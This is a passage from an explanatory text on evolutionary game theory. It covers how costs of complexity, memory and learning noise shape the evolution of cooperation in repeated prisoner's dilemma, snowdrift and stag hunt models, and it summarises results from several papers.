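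In game 1, an extra cost of 0.8x lowers D by 0.8 at every x. Since D has slope −4, the stable investment falls by 0.8/4 = 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. In game 2, an extra cost of 0.3x² prevents the population from branching. The population evolves to an investment of 0.48 and stays there, because a mutant investing y has invasion fitness −0.1(y − 0.48)², which is negative for every y other than 0.48.

The shape of a cost matters more here than its size. Adding a cost of 0.8x to game 2 would move the branching point to 0.27, but the population would still split there. Adding 0.3x² would prevent branching, even though at full investment it comes to 0.3, less than half of the linear cost. A cost of the form qx² must have q above 0.2 to prevent branching.

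### Calls that speed up

Jadoul and colleagues applied this reasoning to animal sounds in a model. Some animals, including the African penguin and the thrush nightingale, produce sequences of calls that get faster. Jadoul and colleagues asked whether this acceleration could evolve if individuals benefited from calling at the same time as others.

In the model, each individual produces ten syllables of equal length. The acceleration rate a is the length of one interval between syllable onsets divided by the sum of that interval and the next. A rate of 0.5 means an even rhythm. At 0.51, each interval is about 4 per cent shorter than the one before. The maximum is about 0.532, at which the last interval shrinks to the length of a syllable. The payoff to an individual with rate a whose partner has rate b is

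Π(a,b) = O(a,b) − c(a),

where O(a,b) is the expected overlap between the two sequences and c(a) is the physical cost of calling faster. The overlap is an average over all possible starting times, because the model assumes that callers don't control exactly when they start relative to each other. The cost depends only on the caller's own rate, so it is a cost outside the game.

Faster sequences overlap more, and the model population does better if everybody accelerates. But at high rates, the cost makes it better for each individual to accelerate less than its partner. The highest payoff in the model goes to an individual with a rate of 0.52 whose partner has a rate of 0.53. The pairwise invasibility plot shows that mutants with higher or lower rates cannot invade a resident population at about 0.51, so the acceleration stops there, well short of the maximum.

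Jadoul and colleagues then calculated the chain of uniform populations for 21 rates between 0.49 and 0.53, with 100 individuals and β = 1. The population spent about 58 per cent of its time in a stable range from 0.506 to 0.514, and only about 5 per cent below that range, where the rhythm is nearly even. They also simulated 100 populations that started with an even rhythm and changed by small mutations. The median rate rose quickly to about 0.513, and other population sizes, selection intensities and mutation sizes gave similar results.

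The stable rates broadly match recordings of African penguins. This is encouraging but limited evidence for the explanation, because the stable range depends on the cost the modellers assumed. A steeper cost would lower the range, just as a cost of 0.8x lowers investment in the snowdrift game. The modellers also assumed that overlap benefits the caller, but animals often avoid calling over one another, and biologists can usually explain overlap without supposing any benefit.

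### Is the distinction only bookkeeping?

Because payoffs stand for fitness, we can write the cost into the payoff matrix instead of treating it separately, and Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak did so. The two forms are algebraically equivalent, so the dynamics are the same. We therefore cannot tell from the changing shares of the strategies alone whether TFT has a cost of 0.05 or earns 0.05 less against every opponent for some other reason.

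The distinction matters because a cost that is the same against every opponent has a more limited effect than one that isn't. Toupo and colleagues mention two disadvantages that TFT has and ALLC avoids, complexity and mistakes, and these work differently. Suppose that players in the running example have no complexity cost but occasionally defect by accident. Two TFT players then take turns retaliating for the rest of the game, whereas an ALLC player ignores the slip. If we add up the average effects of one slip by each partner, the losses in points over the rest of the game are:

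| | with a TFT partner | with an ALLC partner |
|---|---|---|
| a TFT player loses | 20 | 1.1 |
| an ALLC player loses | 4.7 | 2 |

ALLC can invade TFT because it loses 4.7 instead of 20. TFT can also invade ALLC, because a TFT player that answers a slip with one defection saves the cost of helping in that round and so loses 1.1 instead of 2. If slips are rare and nobody defects on purpose, the two coexist, with about one player in 18 using TFT. A complexity cost could never produce this outcome, because it lowers TFT's invasion fitness among ALLC players by as much as it raises ALLC's among TFT players.

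Knowing the source of a cost also lets us predict what happens when the game changes. Suppose TFT costs 0.5 per partner, perhaps for learning to recognise that partner. Over an average of ten rounds, this is the k = 0.05 per round of the running example. If the continuation probability rises to 0.99, so that games last 100 rounds on average, the cost per round falls to 0.005 and TFT's barrier against ALLD is 0.8 per cent. If TFT instead costs 0.05 in every round, for paying attention, the barrier is 3 per cent. Both versions give the same matrix for ten rounds, so we can't predict the barrier in the longer game from that matrix alone.

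The costs of some traits cannot be cleanly separated from the game. In the model in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games* (Király, Varga and colleagues, 2024), animals inherit a fighting ability and a probability of playing Hawk. The abilities of both opponents affect who wins a fight and how badly the loser is injured. In the paper's example, the resource is worth 1, losing a fight between equals costs 4, and the stable ability is 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1. A mutant with ability 0.7 wins 53 per cent of its fights with residents, but its injury costs 4.39 when it loses, perhaps because it is reckless. It therefore averages −1.54 per fight, while residents average −1.5 against each other. No single number k describes this disadvantage, because a resident that loses to the mutant also suffers a smaller injury than usual, costing 3.61.

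Király and colleagues found that the share of Hawks multiplied by the cost of losing a fight always equals the value of the resource, whatever the animals' fighting ability, although they had expected evolution to make fights less harmful. If fights become more dangerous, animals escalate less often, and the product stays the same. The size of a cost inside the game can thus affect how often animals incur it, whereas a TFT player incurs the cost of its memory even in a population where nobody defects.

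## Complexity costs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The previous section assumed a cost only for TFT. Comparing all the strategies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma requires a rule that gives each one a cost. Economists usually assign a cost to every state of the automaton that plays the strategy. They then have to decide how this cost enters the comparison of a mutant with a resident. Depending on that decision, theorists have concluded that evolution leads to cooperation, defection, or almost any level of cooperation in between.

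### Counting states

In an automaton, each state gives a move, and the opponent's last move decides which state comes next. Here are the automata for the three familiar strategies:

| Strategy | State | Move | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | D (start) | defect | stay in D | stay in D |
| ALLC | C (start) | cooperate | stay in C | stay in C |
| TFT | C (start) | cooperate | stay in C | go to D |
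| | D | defect | go to C | stay in D |

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) measured a strategy's complexity by the number of states in its automaton. ALLD and ALLC have one state each, and TFT has two. A strategy that answers a defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation needs at least four. In Rubinstein's model, each state has a complexity cost in every round a player keeps it, even if the player never uses it.

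Rubinstein called this measure naive. It ignores how complicated the transitions between states are, and accounting for them can change the conclusions. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, recount that Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram included transitions in the measure in 1990 and found that players then defect in every round in equilibrium.

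### Threats that never come into play

The complexity fee puts TFT and GRIM at a disadvantage to ALLC because players of either strategy never use their defecting state against each other. Rubinstein compared this unused state to institutions and human abilities, which tend to decay when people don't use them.

A punishment can survive the complexity cost if players also use it in normal play, for example by starting with it. The two-state strategy Tat-for-Tit does this. It starts in state D, where it defects, and stays there until the opponent defects, then moves to state C. In state C it cooperates until the opponent defects, then returns to D.

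Two Tat-for-Tit players defect once and then cooperate for good, so they use both states. An ALLC mutant earns −1 in every round because its cooperation keeps Tat-for-Tit in state D. An ALLD mutant earns 0 and 3 in alternate rounds. If the donation game above continues forever, ALLD averages 1.5 against Tat-for-Tit players, who average 2 among themselves. ALLD uses one state fewer, so it does better than Tat-for-Tit only if the fee for the extra state exceeds 0.5 per round.

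### A cost that only breaks ties

Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, assumed that complexity matters only when payoffs are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because they work like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Binmore and Samuelson considered a game that goes on forever and used the average payoff per round. A resident R is stable in their sense if the following holds for every mutant M:

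1. M earns no more than R against R.
2. If they tie against R, then M earns no more than R against M.
3. If they tie there too, then M has at least as many states as R.

Binmore and Samuelson found that only utilitarian strategies, which maximise the two players' total payoff when they play against themselves, can be stable. In the donation game, such strategies cooperate in every round after an opening phase. The result also covers populations in which several automata coexist.

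To see why, suppose a resident cooperates less than it could. It can't have any unused states, because a mutant without them would earn the same payoff with fewer states. Any unexpected move therefore sends the resident to a state it uses in normal play, so a mutant can safely open with an unusual sequence of moves as a signal. If the partner gives the same signal, the mutant cooperates forever. If not, it returns to the residents' normal pattern. The few odd rounds don't affect an average over infinitely many, so against residents the mutant does as well as they do, and against other mutants it does better. The mutant may need many more states, but its higher payoff against its own kind breaks the tie before complexity is considered.

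Tat-for-Tit passes this test, but ALLD and TFT fail it. ALLD fails because TFT earns as much as ALLD does against ALLD, and more than ALLD does against TFT. TFT fails because ALLC earns the same payoffs and is smaller.

The result depends on infinite repetition. Schlag (1993) notes in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* that if each round might be the last, any equilibrium strategy that returns to its first state after every deviation meets the same three conditions. Many such strategies cooperate only part of the time.

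### Complexity before the tie-break

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, kept the infinitely repeated game and the lexicographic preferences but applied the original definition of an ESS to them. The ESS definition first asks who does better among residents. If doing better includes having fewer states at the same payoff, then complexity comes before the tie-break:

| Order of comparison | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij |
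|---|---|---|
| First | payoff against the resident | payoff against the resident |
| Second | payoff against the mutant | number of states |
| Third | number of states | payoff against the mutant |

With this order, ALLD is the only ESS. No strategy earns more than ALLD against ALLD, and the only other automaton with a single state is ALLC, which earns less. Every other mutant has more states and loses on complexity.

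For any resident with two or more states that is in equilibrium with itself, Volij constructs a mutant with the same states and moves, but whose transitions ignore the opponent. From each state, the mutant goes wherever the resident would go if its opponent had just made the same move as itself. The mutant therefore plays like the resident against both residents and other mutants, and it has the same number of states, so the resident is not an ESS. Because the mutant never reacts to defection, ALLD earns at least as much against it as the mutant earns against itself, and ALLD has fewer states. Even a set of strategies connected by neutral mutants cannot be stable if it includes such a resident, because ALLD can invade part of that set.

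Volij reached the same conclusion with a model of learning. In each period, every player looks at a random sample of the others' automata and switches to a best reply, choosing at random if there are several. If the automata have a limited number of states, the population ends up at ALLD with probability one from any starting point. The proof shows that a path to ALLD always exists, but not how long a population takes to reach ALLD.

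### Which of two small quantities is smaller

Volij uses two automata to show how the two definitions differ. Two-Strikes has three states and cooperates until the opponent has defected twice, then defects forever. Latecomer has two states and defects until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates forever.

A Latecomer that meets a Two-Strikes player defects once and then cooperates, so both average 2. Two Latecomers never start to cooperate and average 0. In a population of Two-Strikes players, Latecomer earns the same payoff as Two-Strikes but has fewer states, so it can invade under Volij's order. Under Binmore and Samuelson's order, Two-Strikes resists invasion because it earns more against Latecomers than they earn against each other, even though it is not a Nash equilibrium once players care about complexity.

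If each state has a fixed cost k > 0 and Latecomers make up a share x of the population, their average payoff is 2x lower than that of Two-Strikes players, but they save k. They therefore spread when x is below k/2 and decline when it is above. With k = 0.01, their share settles at 0.5%. Volij's order describes what happens when mutants are rarer than this share, and Binmore and Samuelson's order describes what happens when they are more common. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, also trace the disagreement to the two definitions taking the limits of vanishing costs and vanishing mutant shares in opposite orders.

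Schlag objects that lexicographic preferences don't fit evolutionary dynamics. In the replicator equation, a declining strategy becomes rarer but never disappears, so average payoffs almost never tie exactly. A cost that only breaks exact ties would almost never matter. Schlag therefore used a small positive cost per state.

### A small fee on every state

*Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* (Cooper, 1996) replaces the lexicographic cost in Binmore and Samuelson's model with a finite cost per state. An automaton's net payoff is its average payoff minus k times its number of states. Cooper showed that if k is small enough, a neutrally stable strategy can come arbitrarily close to any payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Economists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

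Such strategies open with n rounds of defection, then repeat a fixed pattern of moves, and return to the opening if the opponent breaks the pattern. In the donation game, ALLD can exploit such a resident at most once every n + 1 rounds, so it averages at most 3/(n + 1) per round. With a long enough opening, this is less than residents earn against each other. If every mutant that behaves differently earns less by a clear margin, a small enough saving from using fewer states can't offset the loss.

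Volij argues that Cooper's result differs from Binmore and Samuelson's because of the definition of stability, not because Cooper uses real rather than lexicographic costs. Neutral stability, which allows mutants that tie with the resident, also gives a folk theorem with lexicographic costs, whereas only ALLD is an ESS with either kind of cost.

The size of k also limits Cooper's result. A resident population earns at most 2 per round, and a member that switched to ALLD would earn at least 0 with a single state. At k = 0.1, no equilibrium strategy can therefore have more than 21 states. Muhammad and Joseph point out that there are only finitely many automata within this limit, so only finitely many levels of cooperation can persist.

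Van Veelen and Garcia extended Cooper's result to games in which each round might be the last. They proved that a neutrally stable strategy must begin by defecting. Schlag had already shown this for every equilibrium in which all players use the same automaton. Suppose the resident starts by cooperating. Its opponent's prospects get worse after each cooperative round and better after each round of mutual defection, so the state with the worst prospects directly follows a cooperative round. An opponent that defects in that round can't end up in a worse state than if it had cooperated, so nothing deters it from defecting, and the resident is not in equilibrium.

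The opening limits what a population can earn. In the table, δ is the continuation probability, and the payoffs are from the donation game before the fee.

| Rounds of defection in the opening | Possible payoffs at δ = 0.6 | Possible payoffs at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 to 1.20 | 1.42 to 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.90 to 1.62 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 1.46 |

The upper limit is the payoff from cooperating in every round after the opening, and the lower limit is what ALLD would earn by exploiting the resident after each opening. At δ = 0.6, no neutrally stable strategy can earn between 0.72 and 1.13. Not every payoff within these ranges is possible. When δ is below 1/3, only ALLD is stable.

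### The invasion barrier of always defecting

With any positive fee, ALLD is an ESS, and van Veelen and Garcia showed that a single invasion barrier protects it against every mutant. Take a mutant S with N states that cooperates in the first round. With the benefit b and cost c of the donation game, the four net payoffs are:

- ALLD against ALLD earns −k.
- S against ALLD earns at most −(1 − δ)c − Nk, because it wastes at least the first round.
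- ALLD against S earns at least (1 − δ)b − k.
- S against S earns at most b − c − Nk.

In the best case for the mutant, its disadvantage when rare is (1 − δ)c + (N − 1)k. The fees cancel from the sum of the two invasion fitnesses, as in the previous section, and the sum comes to δ(b − c) in absolute value. The barrier is therefore at least

[(1 − δ)c + (N − 1)k] / [δ(b − c)].

ALLC is the only one-state mutant that cooperates in the first round, and ALLD beats it at every share. All the others have at least two states, so with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9 their invasion barrier is at least (0.1 + k)/1.8, which is the barrier for TFT. Mutants that first cooperate in a later round have a higher barrier. Mutants that always defect but have more states than ALLD can never invade, because they earn the same payoffs as ALLD and have a higher complexity cost.

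As the fee approaches zero, the barrier approaches a positive limit, which is 5.6 per cent at δ = 0.9. But if the fee is exactly zero, STFT is a neutral mutant of ALLD and lets cooperative strategies invade.

When δ is 1, the barrier against a two-state mutant is k/(b − c), or k/2 in the donation game, which shrinks to zero as the fee does. Schlag proved that the share of mutants ALLD can resist shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1 and the fee approaches 0 together, because GRIM needs fewer and fewer players to take over. So although ALLD is the most secure strategy by the definition of an ESS, it may be easy to displace in long games with low costs.

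### Cooperative equilibria and mutants of equal size

A complexity cost per state can't prevent indirect invasions of cooperative equilibria, because the neutral mutants that start them need no extra states. For example, changing one transition in Tat-for-Tit, so that state C leads back to itself even after a defection, produces a mutant that Schlag calls a toothless look-a-like. Like Tat-for-Tit, it stays in state D until the opponent defects, but from then on it cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. It earns the same payoff as Tat-for-Tit against both Tat-for-Tit and itself, and has the same complexity cost, so its share of the population can drift.

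At δ = 0.9 and before the fee, Tat-for-Tit players earn 1.8 from each other, while ALLD earns 1.42 from them and 2.7 from the toothless players. With a fee of 0.01 per state, ALLD can invade once toothless players make up about 29 per cent of the population.

A mutant that tests its opponent can invade much sooner. In one of Schlag's examples, a three-state automaton defects twice, then cooperates from then on if its opponent retaliates and otherwise keeps defecting. It earns 1.73 from Tat-for-Tit players and 2.7 from players that don't retaliate, so it can invade once those players make up more than about 8 per cent of the population. The same reasoning applies to every equilibrium with some cooperation, so none of them is robust against indirect invasions.

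The clever mutant can also protect Tat-for-Tit. If a few such mutants are always present, toothless players do worse than Tat-for-Tit players because the mutants keep exploiting them, so the toothless share can't drift high enough for the mutant to spread. Schlag proved that, when such exploiters are always present, a set of strategies containing Tat-for-Tit withstands small disturbances if δ is close enough to 1 and the fee is small enough. This set doesn't become easier to dislodge as the fee vanishes. With the payoffs used here, the combined share of other strategies it can resist approaches one sixth, while the corresponding share for ALLD approaches zero. The protection holds only as long as the exploiters don't die out, which an infinite population guarantees but a finite one doesn't.

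### Almost neutral mutants

These results suggest that defection should prevail whenever complexity has a cost, since ALLD has an invasion barrier and every cooperative equilibrium is vulnerable to drift. Van Veelen and Garcia tested this in simulations with payoffs of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector, which is the donation game with 1 added to every payoff. They compared complexity costs of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per state, for continuation probabilities from 0 to 1.

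As the fee fell, average cooperation rose towards its level without a fee. Longer games also favoured cooperation. When δ was 1, a fee of 0.1 was enough to bring cooperation close to zero. Van Veelen and Garcia varied the population size from 2 to 1,024 in a second set of simulations, with a fee of 0.01 and δ = 0.85, and concluded that large populations are bad for cooperation.

The stability of ALLD changes suddenly at a fee of zero, but the simulations showed no sudden change there. This is because an ESS has to resist all invasions in an infinite population, where a mutant with the slightest disadvantage never spreads. In a finite population, a tiny disadvantage makes a mutant only slightly less likely to spread than a neutral one, and that probability changes smoothly with the fee.

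The formula for Fermi imitation shows how this works for STFT, which opens the way from defection to cooperation. It needs one more state than ALLD, so it is behind by k at every share. With a selection intensity of 1, a single STFT player takes over a population of defectors with the following probability:

| Fee per state | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0095 | 0.0006 |
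| 0.01 | 0.0058 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

Van Veelen and Garcia call such mutants almost neutral. In a population of 100, STFT with a complexity cost of 0.001 spreads nearly as often as it would without the cost, and the population can leave ALLD by nearly the same route as before. In a population of 1,000, a cost of 0.01 almost closes this route. The effect depends on the cost multiplied by the population size and the selection intensity, as it did for ALLC and TFT in the previous section.

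How easily a population can leave ALLD by direct invasion also depends on its size. At δ = 1 and k = 0.01, the barrier for TFT is 0.5% of the population. Two TFT players can pass it among 100 players, but it takes about 50 among 10,000.

A small complexity cost reduces cooperation because the invasions that lead to cooperation usually require extra states, while those that lead away from it don't and often save states, as when ALLC replaces TFT.

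The simulations also help reconcile Binmore and Samuelson with Volij. When the fee and the population are small, transitions in which mutants have more states but gain from cooperating with each other are relatively common. When the fee or the population is large, saving on states matters more, and ALLD prevails. But even when δ was 1 and the fee approached zero, the simulated populations did not reach the full cooperation that Binmore and Samuelson's result might suggest. Van Veelen and Garcia attribute this to strategies with unused punishment states. Binmore and Samuelson's conditions exclude these strategies, but the disadvantage of an unused state vanishes as the fee approaches zero. Some of these strategies cooperate only part of the time and punish any deviation forever, so a mutant can't find out how they respond without ruining its own payoff.

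### Later work

Muhammad and Joseph calculated the highest fee at which cooperation can survive. They considered pairs of players in an infinitely repeated game and asked when neither player gains by switching to another automaton. Their main construction, the password machine, generalises Tat-for-Tit. It defects for N rounds and cooperates only if the opponent has defected in each of them as well. If the opponent later defects, it starts again from the beginning. A longer password makes exploitation less profitable but costs more states. The highest fee at which two such machines are in equilibrium is

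[N(b − c) − c] / [N(N + 1)]

in the donation game. Muhammad and Joseph proved that if the fee exceeds the largest value of this formula over all N, no equilibrium ends in mutual cooperation.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives 0.5 for N = 1 and N = 2, and less for longer passwords. Cooperation can survive a fee of up to a quarter of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With b = 2, the gain from mutual cooperation is halved, and the limit falls from 0.5 to one sixth. These limits are conditions for equilibrium only. Indirect invasions remain possible below them, because the toothless version of Tat-for-Tit has as many states as Tat-for-Tit itself and so incurs the same total fee.

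Cooperation is harder to sustain if players can replace their automata during the game. Once two Tat-for-Tit players have started to cooperate, neither needs state D, and each can save the fee by dropping it. Rubinstein proved for lexicographic costs that an equilibrium in which no player benefits from such a replacement can't end in mutual cooperation, and Muhammad and Joseph proved the same for any positive fee. In some of these equilibria, players take turns exploiting each other. This requires one player to start by cooperating and the other by defecting, which two copies of the same automaton can't do.

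Other work has tested how far the results depend on lexicographic costs. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, showed that if memory has a real cost and players can randomize over automata, the full range of equilibrium payoffs of the ordinary repeated game returns. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, examined a similar result for games where players exchange messages before they try to coordinate. An earlier paper had found that a lexicographic cost of lying makes the efficient outcome the only stable one in these games. Heller showed that this result comes from the discontinuity in the preferences, not from small costs of lying as such, and doubted that such a discontinuity suits evolutionary models.

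Complexity costs harm cooperation less when a population regularly uses its punishments. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) adds a small cost to every strategy that responds to what others do. With this cost, players who help those with a good record and punish defectors lose to ALLC, just as TFT does. But if these players also help others after receiving help, cooperation withstands modest costs. Some defectors remain in that population and protect it from rival conditional strategies, much as Schlag's exploiters protect Tat-for-Tit from the version of it that does not punish.

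All these models base complexity costs on the states needed in a single game. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that an individual plays many different games in its lifetime and that the costs add up. One sophisticated strategy that works in all of them can have a lower total complexity cost than many simple ones, so counting states game by game may overstate the advantage of simplicity.

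## Competition between ways of remembering and learning

A strategy with few states can win because it has lower complexity costs, but a simple type of player can also win when there are no such costs. Two models show this, one of memory and one of how players learn, and both use the same two-level method.

At the lower level, two players with fixed abilities, such as a good and a poor memory, meet many times and keep adjusting their strategies to each other. The modeller averages each player's payoff over this process. At the upper level, the averages form the payoff matrix of a new game, in which abilities take the place of strategies. Pairwise invasion analysis then applies as usual. The method assumes that players change their behaviour much faster than a population changes its abilities, which is plausible if people learn strategies but inherit their capacity to remember. *Misspecified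 learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) is an economists' version in which the competing types are people with different and possibly mistaken models of the world. A model spreads if its adherents earn more.

### Players with different memories

Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022), in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, compared three types of player in a donation game that goes on forever:

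- An unconditional player cooperates with the same probability in every round.
- A reactive player has two probabilities of cooperating, one for each move its partner may have made in the last round. TFT is a reactive strategy.
- A memory-one player has four probabilities, one for each combination of its own and its partner's last moves. Win-stay, lose-shift needs this much memory.

Each type can play every strategy available to the types above it in the list. A memory-one player that finds its best strategy should therefore never do worse than a reactive player against a partner whose strategy is fixed.

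The players learn by introspection dynamics. At each step, one of the two players, chosen at random, considers a random new strategy from those its memory allows. It compares its current payoff with the payoff the new strategy would earn against its partner's current strategy, and switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gain)). Fermi imitation uses the same formula, but here a player compares two strategies of its own instead of copying another player.

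Schmid and colleagues set the benefit of cooperation to 1 and simulated a billion learning steps for each pairing. At a cost of 0.2 and β = 100, a reactive player averaged 0.402 and its memory-one opponent 0.377. At this β, the reactive player won its matches against both other types at every cost from 0.1 to 0.9.

Winning a match is not the same as invading, however. Two memory-one players earn 0.478 each, so a lone reactive player among them is worse off than they are, even though it beats each of them. Two reactive players earn 0.382 each, slightly more than a lone memory-one player gets from them. Neither type can invade the other. The payoffs that Schmid and colleagues report for β = 100 give these invasion fitnesses:

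| Cost | Reactive among memory-one | Memory-one among reactive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.098 | +0.021 | memory-one replaces reactive |
| 0.2 | −0.076 | −0.005 | memory-one spreads if above 6% |
| 0.3 | −0.034 | −0.019 | memory-one spreads if above 36% |
| 0.4 | −0.005 | −0.024 | memory-one spreads if above 83% |
| 0.5 | +0.007 | −0.023 | reactive replaces memory-one |

Unconditional players cannot invade either of the other types at these costs. The player with the smaller memory thus wins outright only when the cost of cooperation is high. When the cost is very low, the memory-one player takes over the population even though it loses the match.

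At a cost of 0.5, the game between reactive and memory-one players is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A reactive player earns 0.142 from a memory-one partner, two memory-one players earn 0.135 each, two reactive players earn 0.114 each, and a memory-one player earns 0.091 from a reactive partner. A reactive player therefore earns more than a memory-one player would against either type of partner, yet two reactive players earn less than two memory-one players. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma, in which the type that earns the most among its own kind can be invaded by another type.

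They also followed all three types at once with the replicator equation. At β = 1, unconditional players took over whatever the cost of cooperation. At β = 10, memory-one players never survived, and the population ended up reactive, unconditional or a mixture of the two. At a cost of 0.6, for instance, reactive players replaced both other types and earned 0.140, while a population of memory-one players would have earned 0.154. Memory-one players persisted only when selection was strong and the cost of cooperation was low. At β = 1,000 and a cost of 0.4, memory-one and reactive players each resisted invasion by the other.

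Memory dilemmas also appeared in many snowdrift games. Schmid and colleagues found the reverse in some games where cooperating is always the better move. In those games, players with the smaller memory earned more among themselves, but players with the larger memory could invade.

### Why a smaller memory can win

When cooperation is hard to sustain, a player needs to find a strategy that almost always defects, and a shorter memory makes the search easier. Suppose a player draws each of its probabilities of cooperating uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An unconditional strategy has one probability, which falls below 0.1 one time in ten. A reactive strategy has two, one for each move its opponent could have made, and both fall below 0.1 one time in 100. A memory-one strategy has four, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and all four fall below 0.1 one time in 10,000.

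Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four numbers for every type. In one version, they averaged the numbers in pairs to make a reactive strategy and averaged all four to make an unconditional one. Averages are rarely extreme, so the players with smaller memory lost their advantage, and memory-one players won at every value of the cost. In another version, they kept the most extreme numbers instead of averaging, and the memory dilemma returned. This is strong evidence that smaller memory is favoured because extreme strategies are easier to find, not because of forgetting itself.

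Other changes mattered less. Drawing the probabilities mostly from near 0 and 1 had little effect. When players copied their partners 5 per cent of the time, the dilemma weakened, and neither of the two larger memories could invade the other over a wide range of costs.

A different learning rule also favours the reactive player. In Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning in prisoner's dilemma*, learning is deterministic, and each probability moves steadily in the direction that raises the player's payoff. Against a fixed opponent, the memory-one player learns more slowly than the reactive player but ends up with a higher payoff. When both players learn, the reactive player usually exploits the memory-one player, which becomes more forgiving of defection.

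More options do not always hurt, though. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-level method to players with different lists of moves, drawn from cooperating, defecting and staying out of the game for a small fixed payment. A player that can either cooperate or stay out learns to cooperate with its own kind and to stay out when it meets a defector. With a benefit of 1.7, a cost of 1 and a payment of 0.25, a population of such players keeps out pure defectors if β is at least 1.56, but at lower values the players stop playing with defectors too slowly.

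### How much noise a learner should have

In the models so far, β is the same for every player. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) treats it as an inherited trait called payoff sensitivity. Players with lower sensitivity learn more noisily. Two players with fixed sensitivities choose between cooperating and defecting and learn by introspection dynamics, and their average payoffs determine which sensitivities can invade which.

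It seems obvious that a more sensitive learner should do better, and in the donation game it does. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, defecting gains 1 whatever the partner does, so a player with sensitivity y cooperates a fraction 1/(1 + e^y) of the time. A mutant with sensitivity y among residents with sensitivity x has an invasion fitness of

s_x(y) = 1/(1 + e^x) − 1/(1 + e^y),

which is positive whenever y is larger than x. Sensitivity therefore rises without end, while the average payoff of the population falls towards zero. Couto and colleagues found the same endless rise in most prisoner's dilemmas.

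The snowdrift game is different. In their example, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, it earns 0.1 and the defector earns 1.5. Each player would rather be the one who defects. The formulas of the model give these average payoffs for sensitivities of 2 and 16:

| | against 2 | against 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sensitivity 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

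When the two types meet, the noisier one earns more, 0.735 against 0.628, because its partner responds to its noise. Suppose the noisy player is cooperating and the sensitive one is defecting. The noisy player would lose only 0.1 by defecting, so it switches 45 per cent of the time when it gets the chance, and both players then earn nothing. The sensitive player can now earn 0.1 by cooperating and, given the chance, does so 83 per cent of the time. The noisy player then earns 1.5 and would lose 0.5 by switching back, which it does only 27 per cent of the time. The pair spends 42 per cent of its time in the outcome the noisy player prefers and 35 per cent in the one the sensitive player prefers.

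Each type can invade the other, since 0.628 exceeds 0.618 and 0.735 exceeds 0.727. When sensitivity can take any value and changes in small steps, it rises from 0 and stops at 5.58, where neither slightly noisier nor slightly more sensitive mutants can invade.

In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but defecting may be safer for a player unsure of its partner. If defecting is safer, two equally sensitive learners settle on mutual defection more often as their sensitivity increases. A noisy player sometimes cooperates anyway, and a sensitive partner then cooperates too. In the example that Couto and colleagues studied, sensitivity rises to 3.01, and then the population splits into two groups. One group ends up choosing almost at random, and the other nearly always chooses its best reply. The split raises the average payoff.

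Couto and colleagues checked the invasibility plots behind these predictions by simulating populations of 10,000 or 20,000 players that started at a sensitivity of 0. One newborn in 200 was a mutant, whose sensitivity changed by at most about 0.05, and individuals competed to reproduce based on payoffs from only three encounters each. Sensitivity kept rising in the prisoner's dilemma, settled close to the predicted value in the snowdrift game, and branched in the stag hunt. They show only one run of each game, but the agreement is good for such noisy payoffs.

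Each kind of game has exceptions. In a prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator gains very little, sensitivity can stop at a finite value, because a player that sometimes cooperates makes its partner more likely to do so. In the snowdrift game, it stops if defecting on a cooperator gains more than cooperating with a defector, or if a lone cooperator earns more than the defector it meets. Stag hunts branch only if defecting is the safer choice. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules. The plots often looked quite different, but under every rule, sensitivity stopped at a finite value in some games.

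Learners' goals can evolve in the same way. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, found that learners who care only about their own payoff are unstable in most of the classical repeated games between two players. Selection instead favours learners who also care about their partner's payoff.

### What a small cost would change

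Neither Schmid and colleagues nor Couto and colleagues impose a cost on the more capable player, so a simple type's success does not prove that complexity is costly. Adding a cost from outside the game to their numbers shows how easily we could confuse the effect of that cost with the effect of the game itself.

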